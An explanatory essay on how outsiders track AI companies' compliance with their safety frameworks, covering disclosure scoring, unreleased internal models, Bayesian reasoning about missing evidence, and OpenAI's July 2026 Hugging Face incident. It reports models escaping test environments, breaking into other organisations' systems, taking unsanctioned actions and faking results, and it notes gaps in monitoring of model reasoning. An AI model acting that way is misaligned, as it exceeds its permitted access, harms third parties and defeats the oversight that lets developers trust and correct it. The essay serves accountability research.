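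Rewarding disclosure can be reasonable, because outsiders need documents to check anything, and a company that publishes more to raise its score gives them more to check. But companies may also learn to add wording just to gain points. Anthropic, for example, got no point for limiting access to its weights because it had described its access controls without specifically saying that they covered the weights. One more sentence in its policy might have earned the point, whether or not anything changed inside the company.

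A tracker can reduce this problem by scoring disclosure separately. On AI Lab Watch, xAI got 28% for sharing information about risks, almost as much as OpenAI's 32%, but only 1% for risk assessment. Its overall score of 3% doesn't show this contrast.

Governments could do more by changing the promises themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly on their compliance, for instance six months after signing. A company that published nothing would then be breaking a promise, and a scorer could give it zero for reporting without guessing what it was doing in private.

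## What public documents cannot show

Even a careful tracker may not know whether a company kept a promise, because much of what companies do is never made public. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from observing a model, from process evidence, which concerns what the company does. The paper is about model specs, the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave, but the distinction works just as well for safety frameworks. Test scores are behavioural evidence, while minutes showing that a committee discussed those scores before the release would be process evidence.

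Outsiders can produce behavioural evidence themselves once a model is on sale, but they depend almost entirely on the company for process evidence. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team a month earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A tracker with only public documents can't settle the question and should record both accounts.

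Even when a company describes its processes, it may leave out an important one. Chan gives the example of xAI's August 2025 framework, which did not describe any measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the standing instructions xAI gives its chatbot, Grok. The month before, someone had made such a change, and Grok then made frequent antisemitic comments.

### What stays hidden

Security is the hardest thing to judge from outside. Stein-Perlman could not find a public criterion that captured his impression that Google's security was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and he put disclaimers about this in several places on AI Lab Watch. Even checking whether employees have physical security keys would prove little, because a company can give everyone a key and still leave one server open to attack. Companies also keep security details secret to avoid helping thieves.

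Models that a company uses only internally are almost as hard to follow. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to important AI agents even if it never releases them, but it promises to publish results only for "major deployments" and doesn't say whether internal use can count as one. It could therefore test an internal model, follow all its own rules and publish nothing. Internal models may matter the most. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect them to usually be more capable than companies' public models, and point out that companies may run them with fewer safeguards.

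Anthropic has disclosed more about one such model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a risk report in which Anthropic said that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, and that it had no plans to release the model. Anthropic's policy requires these reports every few months, whether or not it is releasing anything, so they can cover models that would be missed if reports were required only at release.

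Companies may also run tests and not report them. At OpenAI, the full results go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the company may redact or summarise the public version. A tracker can list the tests in an older model's system card and ask about any that are missing from the new one. But it cannot spot the omission of a test that the company has never mentioned. A company that ran 20 tests and published the 12 most reassuring results would look the same as one that ran only 12.

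Public documents also often don't show how much time testers had. Elicitation takes time, so a rushed test can make a model look less capable than it is, and Chan warns that tight deadlines could lower the quality of tests. Companies occasionally give some dates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days. It announced a final rating on 1 September. A tracker can work out from these dates that the assessment took more than three weeks, but not how long the testers spent on any one test.

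Finally, companies tell governments things they don't tell the public. SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that this is not the same as public reporting. The White House also reviews new models, and much of its approach is secret. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* calls the result a regulatory "black box".

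A company could keep a promise to share information with officials without leaving any public trace. It could also tell officials very little and claim to have briefed the government, and outsiders could not check. Other officials may not know what the company shared either, because some state laws restrict what a state can pass on about companies' internal use of their models.

### What silence is worth

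If a tracker finds no evidence that a company kept a promise, that is some reason to think the company didn't keep it. How strong a reason depends on how often companies that keep such promises publish evidence of it.

Suppose 100 companies make the same promise and 70 keep it. Of those 70, 42 (60%) publish evidence. Of the 30 that break the promise, three (10%) appear to have kept it, perhaps because they describe a plan as if they had already carried it out.

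| | Tracker finds evidence | Tracker finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the promise | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Broke the promise | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Before searching, the tracker should give any one company a 70% chance of having kept the promise. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 28 ÷ 55, or about 51%. If it finds evidence, the chance rises to 42 ÷ 45, or about 93%. A tracker who treated every search that found nothing as proof of a broken promise would be wrong about half the time.

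The result is very different for other kinds of promise. Companies seldom publish much about security, so suppose that only 10% of those that keep a security promise publish evidence of it, and that 2% of those that break it publish something that looks like such evidence. If a tracker finds nothing, the chance that the company kept its promise falls only from 70% to 68%, a change hardly worth recording. If the promise was to publish a document, every company that kept it has published something. Suppose the tracker overlooks one such document in 20 and never mistakes a broken promise for a kept one. Finding nothing then lowers the chance from 70% to about 10%.

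The one-in-20 figure may be optimistic, because Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep.

Trackers should also avoid counting the same silence several times. In the first example, if three documents each gave an independent chance of finding evidence, finding none in any of them would lower the estimate from 70% to about 17%. But if the company has decided not to write about the subject, the second and third documents add almost no information, and the estimate stays near 51%.

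If a company has not disclosed an incident, that does not show that none occurred. In July 2026, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, and warned that other companies might have had similar incidents without revealing them. A few weeks later, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A tracker who listed Meta in July as having had no such incidents would have had to correct the entry.

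### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released. Another was more capable and unreleased. AI safety experts then asked whether the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, which a model does if it meets either of two conditions:

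- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached this threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

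For GPT-5.6 Sol, a tracker could at least start from OpenAI's public rating of High. The unreleased model had no system card, so a tracker had no rating, test result or list of safeguards to compare with the framework.

Johnston told Nolan he thought the threshold applied because the model had worked on its own over a weekend, trying different approaches and combining several unknown flaws. He hesitated over the words "of all severity levels" because they might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

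His doubt applies only to the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, though people could still argue about whether the strategy was new, how well protected Hugging Face was, and how general the models' goal was. OpenAI had published too little by then for outsiders to settle these questions.

Nathan Calvin of Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased model was Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. It called the incident unprecedented, said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and promised to publish a technical report.

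OpenAI finished the report in late August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary describes the main model as an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had never intended to release. It does not give the model a threshold rating. OpenAI has since deactivated the model, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't test it.

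Two of OpenAI's other statements show that it had not rated either of the July models as Critical. On 7 August, it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, as Critical and called it the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI may have tested the unreleased July model and found it below the threshold, or it may never have given it a formal rating.

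The Astra announcement also gives some idea of how OpenAI interprets the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, one of which gave it full control of the machine. This fits Johnston's guess that OpenAI might want to see more serious flaws. But the announcement doesn't show the minimum capability needed to meet the threshold, so it leaves open whether the July model qualified.

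It's also unclear whether OpenAI kept its pledge to halt development in Astra's case. After the July incident, it paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August, it paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, but other work continued. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

OpenAI's halt was only partial, and the pledge has no exception for smaller-scale work. But the pledge ends once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI did not say when it had done so. If it had specified them by 7 August, it had no duty to halt. A tracker should list the pledge as unresolved and include the relevant dates.

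OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still planning the revision. Because this was an expectation rather than a commitment, missing it was not a breach.

The August review revealed facts about OpenAI's processes that a system card would be unlikely to include. OpenAI admitted that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning covered most of its internal use of coding agents but had not been running on the tests involved. An internal team had also noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI needed safeguards of this general kind, but outsiders learned of the gap in monitoring only after an attack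 on another company.

The problem of unreleased models has since grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. The sources are anonymous and are partly giving opinions about what is safe, so a tracker can't record a breach based on their claims. But if they are right about the models' abilities, even the newest system cards describe models much less capable than the ones that worry the companies' staff.

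### Evidence from other sources

Other kinds of evidence can reach some of what public documents leave out.

| What is hidden | What might reveal it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of security | Outside audits, incident reports | The company may limit the audit, and nobody may notice a theft |
| Models used only internally | Outside audits, government testing, whistleblowers | Testers need the company's permission or legal powers |
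| Tests run but not reported | Whistleblowers, audits, repeating the tests on the released model | Outsiders may not know which tests to ask about |
| Time allowed for testing | Whistleblowers, outside testers who know their own dates | Each person may know about only one test |
| Information given to governments | Public hearings, officials' own reports | Confidentiality rules |

Outside audits can provide both behavioural and process evidence, but only within the limits the company accepts. METR (2026) reports that, after the July incident, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That makes its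 account of the models' behaviour much stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone.

They learned much less about OpenAI itself. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated the incident. Calvin praised the report but said that it didn't really discuss OpenAI's organisational failures. Because these questions were outside its scope, the report isn't evidence that OpenAI's processes were sound.

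In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Such assessments could supply the process evidence that was missing in August if the assessors can choose what to examine and can publish unwelcome findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against users' intentions.

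Government testers can sometimes examine models before the public can, and they don't depend on the company to describe the results. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how often the models misbehave would also require knowing how many tests each one took. The results show how the models behaved, but they provide little evidence about whether either company followed its own procedures.

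Whistleblowers are often the best source of evidence about a company's internal processes. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation internally and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. Staff can know about an unreported test or a rushed deadline long before anyone outside does. Insiders said that OpenAI had not delivered the computing power it had promised in its 20% pledge. But employees may see only part of what happened, and reporters often can't name them, so a tracker should look for several people with separate knowledge or for a document that supports their account.

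Current laws require very few incident reports. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought it was unclear whether the July attack met every part of that definition. California's emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

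Even when companies must report an incident, officials may learn little, because the laws require hardly more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI has since asked California to also require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and quotes an executive at another AI company who thinks the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. That may be a motive, but the monitoring could still be worth requiring.

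Testing a released model needs the least cooperation from the company. Anyone who can use the model can repeat some of the company's tests or test for behaviour the company didn't report on. For example, Chan points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex discusses avoiding destructive actions but doesn't clearly show that OpenAI tested whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. An outside group could test this, but it couldn't find out how the model behaved inside OpenAI under different safeguards, and a good result wouldn't show that OpenAI had run the test before release.

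### Whether scrutiny makes promises vaguer

A company that makes precise promises and publishes long reports gives trackers more chances to find a breach. Suppose one company makes 40 precise promises and keeps 38, while another makes four and keeps three. The first has twice as many breaches on its record, although it kept 95% of its promises and the second kept only 75%. If the second company's promises are also so vague that no one can prove a breach, its record will show none.

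Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as incident reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card became one of the main pieces of evidence against the company.

Companies might respond by promising less. Chan argues that if companies have to publish evidence that their models follow a model spec, they may make the difficult parts of the spec vague or leave them out. Lawyers may advise them to do the same. According to ZURB, a design company, one lawyer told TechCrunch that a company can face a deceptive marketing claim if it breaks a promise that is too specific. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which partly concerns allegedly deceptive safety claims, will probably make that advice more persuasive.

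Some changes in companies' policies fit this explanation. Google added a condition to its testing rule after the Deep Think dispute, Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53, and xAI and Google DeepMind weakened promises to "may". But none of these cases shows that scrutiny was the cause, since companies also loosen promises for other reasons.

But being specific helped OpenAI, at least on one scorecard. After the July incident, when it was under more scrutiny than ever, OpenAI published some unusually precise rules, including the 30-minute limit for dealing with the most serious monitoring alerts. Guidelight AI Standards, where the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler is chief scientist, later graded five companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. ZURB reports that OpenAI came first with three out of five, mostly because it had paused some work and described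 its steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of any plan.

Scrutiny probably pushes companies towards more cautious wording, especially when a broken promise could lead to a lawsuit, but the evidence is too thin to say how strongly. A better test would compare promises that trackers had publicly challenged with similar ones they had not, and check which group companies weakened more often in their next revisions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

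Trackers can reduce the incentive to make vague promises by marking them as uncheckable rather than kept. Governments can do more because they can influence how commitments are worded. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state the specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A company that signed such a commitment would have much less room to make it vague later.
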